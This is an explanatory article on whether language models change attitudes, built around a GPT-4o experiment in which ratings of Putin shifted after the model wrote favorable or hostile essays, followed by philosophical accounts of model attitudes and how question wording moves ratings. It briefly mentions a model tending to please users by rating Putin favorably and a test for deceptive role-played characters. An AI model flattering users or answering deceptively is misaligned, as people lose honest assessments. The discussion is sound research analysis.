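# Measuring attitude change in language models within and across contexts

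## What happened when GPT-4o rated Putin after writing about him

To measure attitude change in a language model, researchers have it write or read something about a person or a policy, ask it for an evaluation, and compare the answer with the one it gives without that text. In October 2024, a group of psychologists and computer scientists did this with GPT-4o, then a standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. They had it write short essays presenting the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, as either a good or a bad leader, and then asked it to rate him. It rated him more favorably after writing positive essays than after writing negative ones. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) called this attitude change and interpreted it as an analog of people's tendency to bring their opinions into line with their behavior. Other psychologists disagreed, and much of the disagreement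 is about how a language model produces an answer.

### How a chat model comes to give a rating

A language model takes in a stretch of text and puts out probabilities for what comes next. A very large set of numbers, its weights, determines how it gets from one to the other. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay fixed while people use the model. A conversation with ChatGPT leaves them exactly as they were. (A company can swap in a retrained model overnight, but no single chat does that.)

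The context does vary. It is all the text the model reads when it produces its next words, including its own earlier replies. Chat software divides the context into user turns, which hold what the person typed, and assistant turns, which hold what the model wrote back. It sends each new message to the model together with everything above it. So GPT-4o had its essay, word for word, in the conversation above the question, whereas a student would have to rely on the memory of writing one.

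Answers also vary by chance. The software draws the next token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. This is called sampling, and because of it the same question in the same context can get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. One answer is therefore weak evidence, so researchers collect many. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a recent survey of this type, sent each of four Claude models 9,600 requests for every version of its scenario. Each request was a single user turn with nothing before it. The researchers drew one answer per request at temperature 1 and took the digit in the reply as the rating. Lehr and colleagues needed a longer context because their study depended on having something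 in it before the question.

### The design of Study 1

The GPT-4o study was modeled on the induced-compliance experiment, a standard method in human psychology. A researcher gets people to argue for something they oppose, usually in an essay, and then measures whether their attitude has moved toward what they wrote. Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957, attributes the change to the discomfort of having acted against one's own view. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* summarizes a recent replication across many laboratories. Students who wrote in favor of a tuition increase shifted more than students who wrote something neutral, but letting them choose whether to write did not increase the shift.

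For Study 1, Lehr and colleagues held 150 conversations with GPT-4o between October 14 and October 20, 2024. GPT-4o wrote a pro-Putin essay in 50 of them, an anti-Putin essay in another 50, and, as a control, an essay on the normal distribution (the bell curve) in the remaining 50. The target length for each essay was about 600 words.

In the opening message of the Putin conditions, the researchers said they were preparing materials for a future study and wanted essays portraying Putin as either a good or a bad leader. They told the model it could "freely choose which type of essay to write," but added that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. The instruction gave the model an apparent choice while steering it toward one kind of essay. Similar wording has been used in experiments with people. In *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude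 change*, the experimenter told participants in one condition that there were already enough essays on one side before they wrote for the other.

After GPT-4o wrote the essay, the researchers sent it a second message, which was identical in all three conditions. They announced "an unrelated task," told the model not to base its answers on the previous one, and asked for its "true perceptions based on your broad knowledge of Putin and the world." They worried that someone who requests a flattering essay about Putin might seem to like him, and that a model that tends to please its users could rate him highly for that reason alone. They hoped the announcement would prevent this.

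GPT-4o then answered four attitude questions, meaning questions that call for an evaluation: how good a leader Putin is overall, how positive or negative he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and whether he is visionary or short-sighted. Each question used a seven-point scale, with 4 as neutral and 7 as most favorable, and the model could answer between two points.

The researchers put each question in a separate branch of the conversation because the answer to one could easily influence the answer to the next. ChatGPT lets a user edit a sent message and run it again, which replaces the old question and its answer. Each of the four ratings therefore came from a context that held only the request, the essay, the announcement and one question.

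The team collected the data in the ordinary ChatGPT web interface, on three paid accounts. They switched off the "memory" feature, which can carry notes from one chat into another. In pilot runs, GPT-4o had seemed to rate Putin lower on some accounts and days than on others, perhaps because OpenAI was serving different versions to different users. To guard against this, the team ran the conversations in sets of three, one per condition, with each set on a single account and day. They discarded and reran the rare chats in which the model refused. They collected the Study 1 data before they preregistered the project (put their analysis plan on file), but they report that they did not look at the data until afterward.

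GPT-4o usually gave a number along with some prose, and the two occasionally disagreed. For example, it might place Putin in the "slightly to somewhat bad" range, which means 2.5 on the printed scale, but give him a 3.5. The preregistration had no rule for such cases, so the researchers decided after the fact to score words and numbers separately and use the average of the two as the stated rating. The pro-Putin average on the standardized measure described below was almost the same whether calculated from the words alone (1.028) or the numbers alone (1.039).

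### The ratings

These are the average ratings, from 50 conversations per condition.

| Question (1 to 7) | After pro-Putin essay | After control essay | After anti-Putin essay | Pro minus anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall leadership | 4.710 | 3.905 | 3.170 | 1.540 |
| Impact on Russia | 4.570 | 3.030 | 2.435 | 2.135 |
| Economic effectiveness | 5.230 | 4.670 | 4.065 | 1.165 |
| Vision | 5.160 | 5.050 | 4.440 | 0.720 |

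GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership close to "neither good nor bad" after writing an essay on statistics, most of the way to "slightly good" after praising him, and near "slightly bad" after criticizing him. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports gaps of 1.5 points for leadership and two points for impact on Russia, which fit the table.

For their main analysis Lehr and colleagues folded the four ratings into one score. They put each question on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, combined the four, and standardized the result again. A score of 0 then means the average of all 150 conversations, and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above it. The pro-Putin conversations averaged 1.035, the control conversations -0.002 and the anti-Putin conversations -1.033. Because the combined score has a variance of 1 by construction,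 one can read off how much of the variation went with the kind of essay:

$$\frac{1.035^2 + 0.002^2 + 1.033^2}{3} \approx 0.71$$

About 71 percent, then. Everything else (chance in the sampling, differences between accounts and days) made up the remaining 29.

The paper also reports the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Compared with control, d was 2.164 for the pro-Putin essays and 1.795 for the anti-Putin essays, and it was 3.775 between the two kinds of Putin essay. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that these are enormous effects and that people's views of a public figure do not usually move so far after 600 words. The d values are enormous partly because GPT-4o's answers varied so little within a condition, and the raw gaps of one or two points are easier to interpret.

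The combined score shifted by nearly the same amount in both directions, but two of its components did not. The pro-Putin essay raised the rating for impact on Russia by 1.54 points, while the anti-Putin essay lowered it by only 0.60. For vision, the anti-Putin essay lowered the rating by 0.61 points, while the pro-Putin essay raised it by 0.11, too little to distinguish from chance. In both cases, the larger shift was toward the opposite side of the scale from the control rating, which was about 3 for impact on Russia and about 5 for vision. Ratings for leadership and economic effectiveness moved by similar amounts in both directions.

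GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the view in its essay but did not match it. In a larger follow-up that used the same apparent-choice wording, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, estimate what the writer of each essay thought of Putin's leadership. The estimates averaged 6.55 for the favorable essays and 1.19 for the hostile ones. GPT-4o's own leadership ratings in those conversations averaged 4.55 and 3.10, against a control average of 3.83. In both directions, the rating moved a little over a quarter of the way from the control average to the view in the essay. This fraction is rough because the two sets of ratings came from different models.

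### Repetitions and later models

The Harvard Gazette mentions replications with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Egypt's, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, but these were small pilot studies that the team ran before Study 1. They had 10 to 20 conversations per condition and left out the "unrelated task" announcement. They suggest that the result is not limited to Putin. In one of them, GPT-4o rated Xi's leadership at 5.28 after a control essay, 5.58 after a favorable one and 3.23 after a hostile one. Again, the rating moved more when the essay went against GPT-4o's initial leaning.

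Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), who were not part of the original team, repeated the basic procedure three times, also with GPT-4o. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* reports that ratings again shifted in the direction of the essay, but it draws very different conclusions from that result.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and conversations then defaulted to GPT-5.2 (ITPro, *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*). GPT-5.3 Instant followed in March (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). GPT-5.5 was the current model at the time of OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, and newer models have come out since.

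No one seems to have published a repeat of Study 1 on any of these successors by December 2026. The nearest later work is *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), in which researchers simulated classic attitude-change experiments with actors built on language models. They wrote three psychological theories, including Festinger's, into the actors as explicit decision procedures. A minimal actor without any such procedure showed no attitude change in any condition. GPT-4o, by contrast, shifted readily, but neither result is much evidence about the other, because the actor was playing a participant in a scripted simulation and GPT-4o was answering a question about Putin as a chatbot.

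Repeating the experiment exactly may no longer be possible. After February, GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets programs send text to a model, and researchers were still using it to collect ratings in June 2026. But Lehr and colleagues had tried the API in a pilot and abandoned it. In the control condition with apparent-choice wording, GPT-4o refused at least one of the four questions in 12 of 20 rounds, which it almost never did in the web interface. Without control ratings, researchers can still compare the ratings that follow the two kinds of Putin essay, but they can't tell which kind changed the answers or by how much.

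### Why the result does not settle whether an attitude changed

The in-context shift is the difference between a model's ratings with and without some earlier text in its context. The shift in Study 1 was large, and there is little reason to doubt it. It is harder to say whether the shift amounts to a change of attitude.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody measured GPT-4o's attitude before it wrote. In the human experiment on mood mentioned above, researchers asked participants what they thought of a four-year bachelor's degree a full week before the essay. The average was 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 9, so the researchers knew that an essay in favor would conflict with participants' general view. Asking GPT-4o earlier in the same chat would have left its answer in the context, where it could influence the later rating. The control conversations are a sensible substitute, but they show that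 some of the Putin essays were not counter-attitudinal, because they argued for a position GPT-4o already held. Its control rating of Putin's impact on Russia was already on the negative side, and a hostile essay still lowered it by 0.60. Dissonance theory is less able to explain that drop, though one could reply that a harsh essay still goes further than a mildly critical writer's own view.

A greater difficulty is that all 400 ratings that followed a Putin essay came from contexts that still contained the essay and the request for it. Telling the model to disregard the essay did not remove it. Text full of praise for Putin makes further praise more probable, because most of the text a model learns from continues roughly as it began. Lehr and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, calling it a "context window effect," and accepted that it could account for Study 1 taken alone. They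 base their case for something more humanlike on the follow-up, in which they varied how much choice the model appeared to have. Cummins and colleagues dispute that case, and Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) defend it with new data in *Reply to Cummins et al*.

With a person, the obvious next step would be to take the essay away, wait, and ask again. Doing this with GPT-4o means opening a new conversation, where the model has the same weights as before it wrote the essay. So if GPT-4o had an attitude toward Putin that could change in October 2024, it is not obvious where that attitude was stored.

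## What could count as a language model's attitude

Psychologists disagreed about whether and where people store attitudes long before anyone could ask a chatbot for its views. In 2007 the journal *Social Cognition* published a special issue on the subject, and two of its papers took nearly opposite positions.

### Stored or constructed

Fazio (2007), in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, describes an attitude as a link in memory between an object and a summary evaluation of it. "Bread" brings "butter" to mind, and for many people "cockroach" brings up "yuck" in the same way. The links vary in strength. A college basketball fan has strong links for dozens of teams and coaches, while someone who doesn't care about the sport may have none. Fazio argues that attitudes are stored in memory because anyone who has to make decisions needs to learn from experience,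 keep the resulting evaluations and retrieve them quickly. He also argues that psychologists who treat attitudes as just a convenient way of describing behavior can't ask how people learn, store and retrieve these evaluations.

Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that people form an evaluation when they need one, from whatever information is accessible at that moment. He calls the theory that people store their attitudes the "file-drawer" model, a label from Wilson and Hodges, who had also argued in 1992 that attitudes are constructed. On that model, someone asked about Putin opens the Putin drawer and reads out what it contains.

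Very fast tests, which leave no time to deliberate or to make a good impression, also depend on context, though psychologists once hoped they would reveal stored attitudes directly. In one experiment that Schwarz cites, the same photographs of Black faces drew more negative automatic responses when shown in front of an urban street than in front of a church. People also respond automatically to objects they have never seen before, toward which they can't have stored an attitude. Fazio's theory can accommodate these responses, since it allows for objects toward which a person has no attitude yet. It has more trouble explaining why strong attitudes, which resist open persuasion better than weak ones, are no less susceptible to context effects in surveys, such as the order of the questions.

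Schwarz has to explain why people often give the same answer twice. He thinks they do so when they draw on similar information both times, either because the situation is the same or because certain facts always come to mind. He doesn't believe any experiment could settle the dispute, and would instead choose the theory that needs fewer assumptions and leads to better research.

We know from how the software works that GPT-4o computed each rating of Putin when the question arrived, so in that sense it constructed all of them. But the weights it used, which were set in training, make some evaluations of Putin more likely than others in almost any conversation. That is at least a rough counterpart of Fazio's stored link. Writing an essay can affect both a person's judgment today and what they remember tomorrow, whereas in GPT-4o it could affect only the judgment, without changing the weights.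 So if the weights are where a model's attitudes are stored, no attitude in Fazio's sense changed in Study 1. Schwarz would expect the ratings to differ, because GPT-4o was working from different information each time.

### Five candidates

Let $x$ be the attitude question, $y$ the rating, and $c$ the earlier text in the context. A model has a probability for each possible rating rather than one fixed answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write these probabilities as $p(y \mid x, c)$, and as $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ when there is no earlier text. Three possible definitions of a model's attitude are easy to write this way:

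$$\text{baseline: } p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \qquad \text{conversation: } p(y \mid x, c) \qquad \text{average: } \sum_{c} w(c)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

In the average, $w(c)$ is the weight given to each context $c$, and the weights add up to 1. The first of the two remaining candidates is a state inside the model that causes its answers, rather than a pattern in the answers. The second is that the model has no attitude and is only playing a role, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*.

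| Candidate | What the attitude is | Is an in-context shift a change of attitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The answers the model gives with no earlier text | Never |
| Conversation | The answers it would give at this point in this conversation | Always |
| Average | Its answers across many contexts, with some weighting | Not by itself |
| Internal state | Something inside the model that causes the answers | Only if that state changed too |
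| Role-play | Nothing | No, because there was no attitude to change |

The "never" and the "always" follow from the notation alone. The baseline doesn't contain $c$, so only new weights can change it, not anything written in a conversation. Under the conversation definition, a change of attitude is a difference between $p(y \mid x, c)$ and $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, which is exactly what an in-context shift is. Two researchers could therefore agree on every number in Study 1 and still disagree about whether GPT-4o's attitude changed, and more conversations with GPT-4o wouldn't settle it.

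Geng and colleagues define a "belief shift" as a change in a model's stated answer within a conversation. They asked models a question, had them debate or read about the topic, and asked again. After debates about safety and moral dilemmas, GPT-5 had switched sides on 54.7 percent of the questions. The definition suits their aim of warning users that a model's answers can drift over a long session, and they say in a footnote that a model's internal belief may differ from what it states. They also measured behavior by giving the models tasks in which each action implied a position. GPT-5's behavior shifted less often than its answers did (40.6 percent), while Claude 4 Sonnet's shifted more often (40.0 percent against 24.9). A model's statements and actions can therefore suggest different attitudes even within one conversation.

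The average looks like a sensible compromise, but someone has to choose the weights. Take the Study 1 ratings of Putin's impact on Russia, which were 4.570 after a favorable essay, 3.030 after an essay on statistics and 2.435 after a hostile one. Suppose that 60 percent of the contexts contain favorable essays, 30 percent statistics and 10 percent hostile essays. The average is then

$$0.6 \times 4.570 + 0.3 \times 3.030 + 0.1 \times 2.435 \approx 3.89,$$

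which is almost neutral. Swap the shares of favorable and hostile essays and it falls to 2.83, although the model is exactly the same. One could weight contexts by how often real users produce them, but then GPT-4o's attitude toward Putin would depend partly on who its customers were. Or one could give equal weight to each context on a researcher's list, and it would depend on the list. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it.

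An average also conceals how much the answers vary from one context to another. A model that always rates Putin at 4 has the same average as one that gives him a 7 after praise and a 1 after criticism, if praise and criticism are equally common. A standard identity in statistics separates the two sources of variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_c w(c)\,\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, c)}_{\text{chance within a context}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x, c]\big)}_{\text{differences between contexts}}$$

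In Study 1, differences between the three kinds of essay accounted for about 71 percent of the variance in the combined score. If that share were close to zero across a wide range of contexts, the model would have something much like a file-drawer attitude, because it would give about the same evaluation in all of them.

### No context is really empty

The baseline, $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, is the most natural candidate, but a researcher doesn't measure it by opening a new chat and asking GPT-4o what it thinks of Putin. Shanahan and colleagues explain that the software behind a chatbot places a text $s$, which the user normally never sees, before the user's first message. This text, now usually called a system prompt, describes the character the model is to play. The researcher is therefore measuring $p(y \mid x, s)$.

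The difference matters because a system prompt can affect any answer. A company could tell its model to be neutral about living politicians, and the baseline rating of Putin would move toward 4 without any change in the weights. Lehr and colleagues used the ordinary ChatGPT interface, so any text OpenAI placed before their first message was part of all 150 conversations. Each of their control ratings also followed an essay on the bell curve, so these ratings were even further from what an empty context would provide.

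Programmers who use a model through an API can often leave the system prompt blank. It isn't clear that this gets them closer to the model's own view, because the company trained the model to work as an assistant and most people use it with a system prompt. The practical solution is to choose one system prompt $s$, keep it fixed and publish it. This gives a clear baseline for the model together with that prompt, but another prompt might give a different baseline.

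People's answers can also depend on what came before, such as the previous question in a survey or an argument at breakfast. Schwarz points out that changing people's attitudes by persuasion takes skill, but so does measuring them without changing them. If depending on what was just said meant that an answer didn't express an attitude, many human answers wouldn't express one either.

Being confined to one chat isn't enough to disqualify an in-context shift as a change of attitude. There is a real difference between people and models here, since a student who wrote in favor of a tuition increase still remembers doing it the next day, while GPT-4o in a new chat has no trace of its essay. But in *Contextualized Attitude Change*, Gawronski, Rydell and colleagues review findings that people's attitudes, too, sometimes change only in the context where they learned the contrary information.

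### A model told to say the opposite

The conversation definition is too weak to capture what psychologists mean by an attitude, though it may be useful for describing what a chatbot will say next. Suppose a user starts a chat by telling the model to answer every question with the opposite of what it would otherwise say. A model that would have rated Putin at 3 now rates him at 5, so under the conversation definition its attitude has reversed. Few people would say that a student who followed the same instruction in a party game had changed her mind.

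The baseline does better, as long as the instruction comes from the user. If the company put it in the hidden system prompt, a researcher who opened a new chat would record the reversed rating as the baseline. The average can also mislead. On a seven-point scale the opposite of $y$ is $8 - y$, so if half of the researcher's contexts contain the instruction and the model follows it perfectly, the average rating is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{E}[y] + \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - \mathrm{E}[y]) = 4$ for every politician. A researcher would want to exclude those contexts because the answers in them are insincere, but would already need an idea of the model's attitude to call them insincere.

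The student's case is not puzzling, because we assume she still has her opinion while she says the opposite. The internal-state candidate rests on the same assumption about a model.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that behavior is weak evidence of what a language model believes and that its internal states are better evidence. Much of their reasoning also applies to evaluations. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money, and it is doubtful that money would motivate it. However, researchers with access to a model's weights can see and change any number inside it, and restart it from the same state as often as they like. They can also train an internal probe, a simple classifier that uses some of those numbers to estimate whether the model represents a sentence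 as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

One requirement is accuracy, meaning that the state should mostly match the truth on facts the model should know. Otherwise, it can't help explain why the model performs so well. Another is coherence, meaning that the state should be logically consistent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values and a rewording gets the same value as the original. Uniformity means that one method of reading the state should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Finally, the model has to use the state to produce its answers, which researchers can test by editing the state and checking whether the answers change as they should.

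Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the others. An earlier team had trained probes that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes on negated facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

Accuracy is the hardest requirement to apply to attitudes. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude sentences like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from the test of accuracy because there is no agreed answer. "Putin is a good leader" would have to be excluded for the same reason. The other three requirements still make sense for an evaluation, but without accuracy we have to rely on them more, and coherence is a weak test on its own. Many other properties are just as coherent as truth, such as being believed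 by most Westerners. A probe for GPT-4o's evaluation of Putin could instead track how most English-language writers evaluate him, and it might still pass every test of logic.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects to the method more generally, arguing that researchers can't identify a model's beliefs from its internal states without also studying its behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein accept part of this, since a state that never affects what the model writes would fail their test of use. The internal state may also depend on the model's role. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite recent experiments in which a model's internal signals of preference and truth varied with the character it was playing. If so, a probe might reflect the model's role in the party game rather than its own attitude.

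The internal-state candidate still has one large advantage over the baseline and the conversation definition, which is that an experiment could test whether an in-context shift is a change of attitude. After a favorable essay about Putin, the model's internal evaluation of him might rise along with its stated rating, or only the rating might rise. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for the first possibility when they write that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a context. They set no standard for how beliefs should cohere over time, because they think the methods for studying this are too immature.

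### Role-play

Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is misguided to search for the model's own evaluation. They argue that a language model learns in training to continue text as human-written text would continue. The hidden prompt describes a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, so the most likely continuation of a user's question is the answer such a character would give. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description of the character or overrides it, and the role changes. They conclude that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" and that the model has no beliefs or preferences of its own behind the roles.

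Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't even settle on one character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start. They argue that many characters are likewise consistent with the conversation so far, and that each new reply rules some of them out.

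On this account, GPT-4o did not already have an opinion of Putin in Study 1. The favorable essay made it more probable that the writer was someone who thinks fairly well of Putin, and the rating reflected that. The account handles the party game easily, because being contrary is another role. It also removes the difference between sincere and insincere answers that made the game interesting, although Shanahan and colleagues offer a behavioral substitute. When the user regenerates the reply, a character that is making things up will give widely varying answers, while one that is stating something false in good faith will give nearly the same answer each time. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation but give a different answer when someone asks the same question in another. GPT-4o's ratings varied little within a condition and a lot between conditions. On this test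 that looks like deception, but deception is hardly the best explanation, since a character that takes account of what it has just written would produce the same pattern.

The twenty-questions argument is also weaker for ratings than for hidden objects. It depends on the regenerated answers being different. When nearly all of them are the same, the weights and the context have practically determined the answer before anyone asks the question, and that is already something like a disposition to evaluate Putin in a certain way.

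Shanahan and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection. They wrote about base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text, and say it is unclear how well the metaphor holds for models that companies have trained to be assistants. GPT-4o was one of these assistants. Beckmann and Butlin argue that this later training selects one character, the helpful assistant, and makes it stable enough to recognize across conversations. If the same character with the same values appears nearly every time, it is harder to claim that nobody in particular is answering.

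Others object to concluding that a model has no mental states because it predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can't infer how a system reaches its goal from the goal alone. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth about many things because it helped. Predicting text might likewise require a model to keep track of what is true, or of what is good and bad. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor rarely specify which capacity it lacks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) critically examines two related strategies for denying that models have mental states, one based on their behavior not being robust and the other on how they came to produce it.

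Defenders of the role-play view can at least answer the complaint by Hussain and colleagues. These defenders think a language model lacks an evaluation that stays the same when its character changes, which is a specific claim that could be wrong. Even if they are right, the character GPT-4o was playing gave different ratings after different essays, and predicting the next answer still requires $p(y \mid x, c)$.

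### Who would hold the attitude

Suppose two people open ChatGPT at the same moment, and one has GPT-4o write an essay praising Putin while the other has it write one attacking him. Both then ask it to rate his leadership. If the ratings match the averages in Study 1, one person gets a 4.7 and the other a 3.2. Under the conversation definition, both ratings are correct reports of an attitude. So if GPT-4o is what holds the attitude, it has two different attitudes toward Putin at the same time. This isn't ambivalence, because neither conversation has access to the other. The baseline definition avoids this problem by giving GPT-4o a single attitude, but then neither conversation expresses it.

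*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes an exchange in which a user confronted Claude with this lack of connection between conversations. Claude described itself and the other conversation as two parallel instantiations of the same patterns. This description is reasonable, but it depended on context like any other answer from Claude, so it has no special authority.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers what a user is talking to. To avoid arguing about whether models really believe anything, he introduces the term "quasi-belief." A system has a quasi-belief if its behavior makes sense when we interpret it as having the corresponding belief. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a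 map has them about the shape of the apartment. A "quasi-attitude" toward Putin would be just as easy to have, and GPT-4o would certainly have one, though this leaves open which thing exactly has it.

Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's requirements for a holder of such attitudes. It should actually process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, form a single system, and have reasonably coherent quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires that match the ones it appears to have. Chalmers rules out the model because it is an abstract mathematical function that might never run on any computer, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it. A particular piece of hardware doesn't meet the requirements either, because a data center may send successive messages of one chat to different machines, and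 each machine serves many chats at once.

One could instead pick out one model running on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance and think it is the best of the usual options. Chalmers notes that a service may switch models in the middle of a chat while the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. He therefore settles on a "thread", a series of processing steps that each take over the conversation history from the step before.

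If a thread or a virtual instance holds the attitude, the two ChatGPT users are no longer a problem, because they are talking to two different things that have different attitudes toward Putin. The conversation definition also looks more natural, since each of these things has its own $c$. Study 1 becomes stranger, however, because each of the four questions had its own branch of the chat. Every essay therefore had one writer and four successors, each of which gave one rating.

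The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a chat. In Beckmann and Butlin's account, he argues that a person lasts over time because memories, beliefs and traits carry over from one moment to the next, whereas only the transcript and the use of the same weights carry over between steps of a language model's processing. He thinks this is too little for a conversational partner to persist, and calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion." If he is right, GPT-4o's essay and its rating had no common author whose attitude could have changed in between.

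Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than the transcript carries over from one step to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later steps use directly. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such connections to earlier positions. Some of what they carry resembles a plan. When Claude had to rhyme a line with "grab it," a feature for "rabbit" was active before it wrote the line's first word. The system often discards the stored results when a chat moves to another machine, but the same model can rebuild them from the transcript almost exactly. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that the connections are thin, but it doesn't show that they are the right kind of connection. A critic could still say that a state the model can rebuild from the transcript adds little to it.

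Congdon accepts threads up to a point, but doubts that quasi-beliefs matter much if one prompt can invert them. A user who tells the model to play a villain immediately gets the opposite views, and Congdon would call this "prediction" instead of belief. He also asks whether the villain is a new conversation partner. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the possibility that it is. On one view they consider, the mind in a conversation ends when the character changes, and a new one begins. A large enough shift in ratings would then mean that a different individual was answering, and that nobody had changed their attitude. On another view they consider, a single mind is present wherever the model plays the same character. If GPT-4o stayed in its assistant role after both essays, this view brings back the problem of one holder with two incompatible ratings of Putin.

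The choice of holder also affects what researchers can learn by asking again later. With people, researchers can ask the same students before and after the essay. With GPT-4o, the essay could change the thread, which doesn't continue into a fresh context. The model is still there in the fresh context, but the essay couldn't change it. So if the rating returns to normal in a new chat, someone who thinks the model holds the attitude can say that it never changed, while someone who sides with Chalmers can say that the researchers asked a different thread.

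## How the wording and setting of the question change the answer

GPT-4o's rating of Putin depended on the essay, but it could also have depended on how Lehr and colleagues asked for it. Their question, "How good a leader would you say Vladimir Putin is overall?", was one of many ways they could have asked.

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Rate Putin's leadership from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good) |
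| New numbers | Rate it from -3 (very bad) to +3 (very good) |
| Reversed list | The original labels, starting with "very good" |
| Forced choice | Is Putin a good leader or a bad one? Answer with one word |
| Permission to decline | The original, plus "You may also answer 'no opinion'" |
| Reasons first | The original, plus "Explain your reasons before giving a number" |
| Open question | What do you think of Putin as a leader? |

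### What each version changes

To compare ratings from different scales, researchers convert them to a common one. If a scale runs from $a$ to $b$, a rating of $r$ becomes

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a},$$

so the lowest rating is always 0 and the highest 1. A 4 in the original version and a 0 in the version with new numbers both become 0.5. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested how well such conversions hold up. Five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The researchers changed one feature of the scale at a time: the number of points, whether the model could use fractions, or whether the scale included negative numbers. Each change moved the converted scores by about 0.10 on average. On a seven-point scale that would be 0.6 points,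 as much as the hostile essay lowered GPT-4o's rating of Putin's impact on Russia.

This comparison is only a rough guide. The models scored other people's texts rather than giving their own views, and the 0.10 ignores direction, so some of the movement would cancel out in an average. Some of it is also rounding, because a model using a three-point scale without fractions has to label a mildly left-leaning sentence either left or center. Political leaning was fairly stable, with 13 to 15 percent of sentences changing category (left, center or right), compared with 29 to 40 percent of comments for toxicity. Jo and colleagues suggest that negative numbers make the toxicity scale confusing because toxicity has no opposite. Leadership can be good or bad, so a scale from -3 to +3 should cause fewer problems there. Detailed scoring guidelines made almost no difference.

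The labels on a response scale also affect the answers. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares models' choices among policy proposals with those of people in Chile, France and Brazil. When the researchers labeled the ends of the scale with words, the political divisions in the models' choices moved closer to the human ones in all six comparisons. But the models' consistency between two orders of presentation improved only in Chile, from 0.689 to 0.745. In France it dropped by 0.134, to 0.625, and in Brazil by 0.168, to 0.569.

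Reversing the list of options is mostly a problem for small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a very small model, by about 0.20 after conversion, or 1.2 points out of seven. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 7 or 8 billion weights were sensitive to the order of "agree" and "disagree" options, while models with 70 billion or more were robust. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues had 43 models vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. Shuffling the options left the answers largely unchanged, except for those of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Using each order half the time is still worthwhile, since it needs no extra runs and cancels most of the effect in the average.

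A forced choice can exaggerate one shift and hide another. In Study 1, the favorable essay raised the leadership rating from 3.9 to 4.7, across the midpoint of the scale. A model that answered "good" or "bad" in line with those ratings would usually have switched from "bad" to "good." The hostile essay lowered the rating for vision from 5.05 to 4.44, but the same model would have kept answering "visionary."

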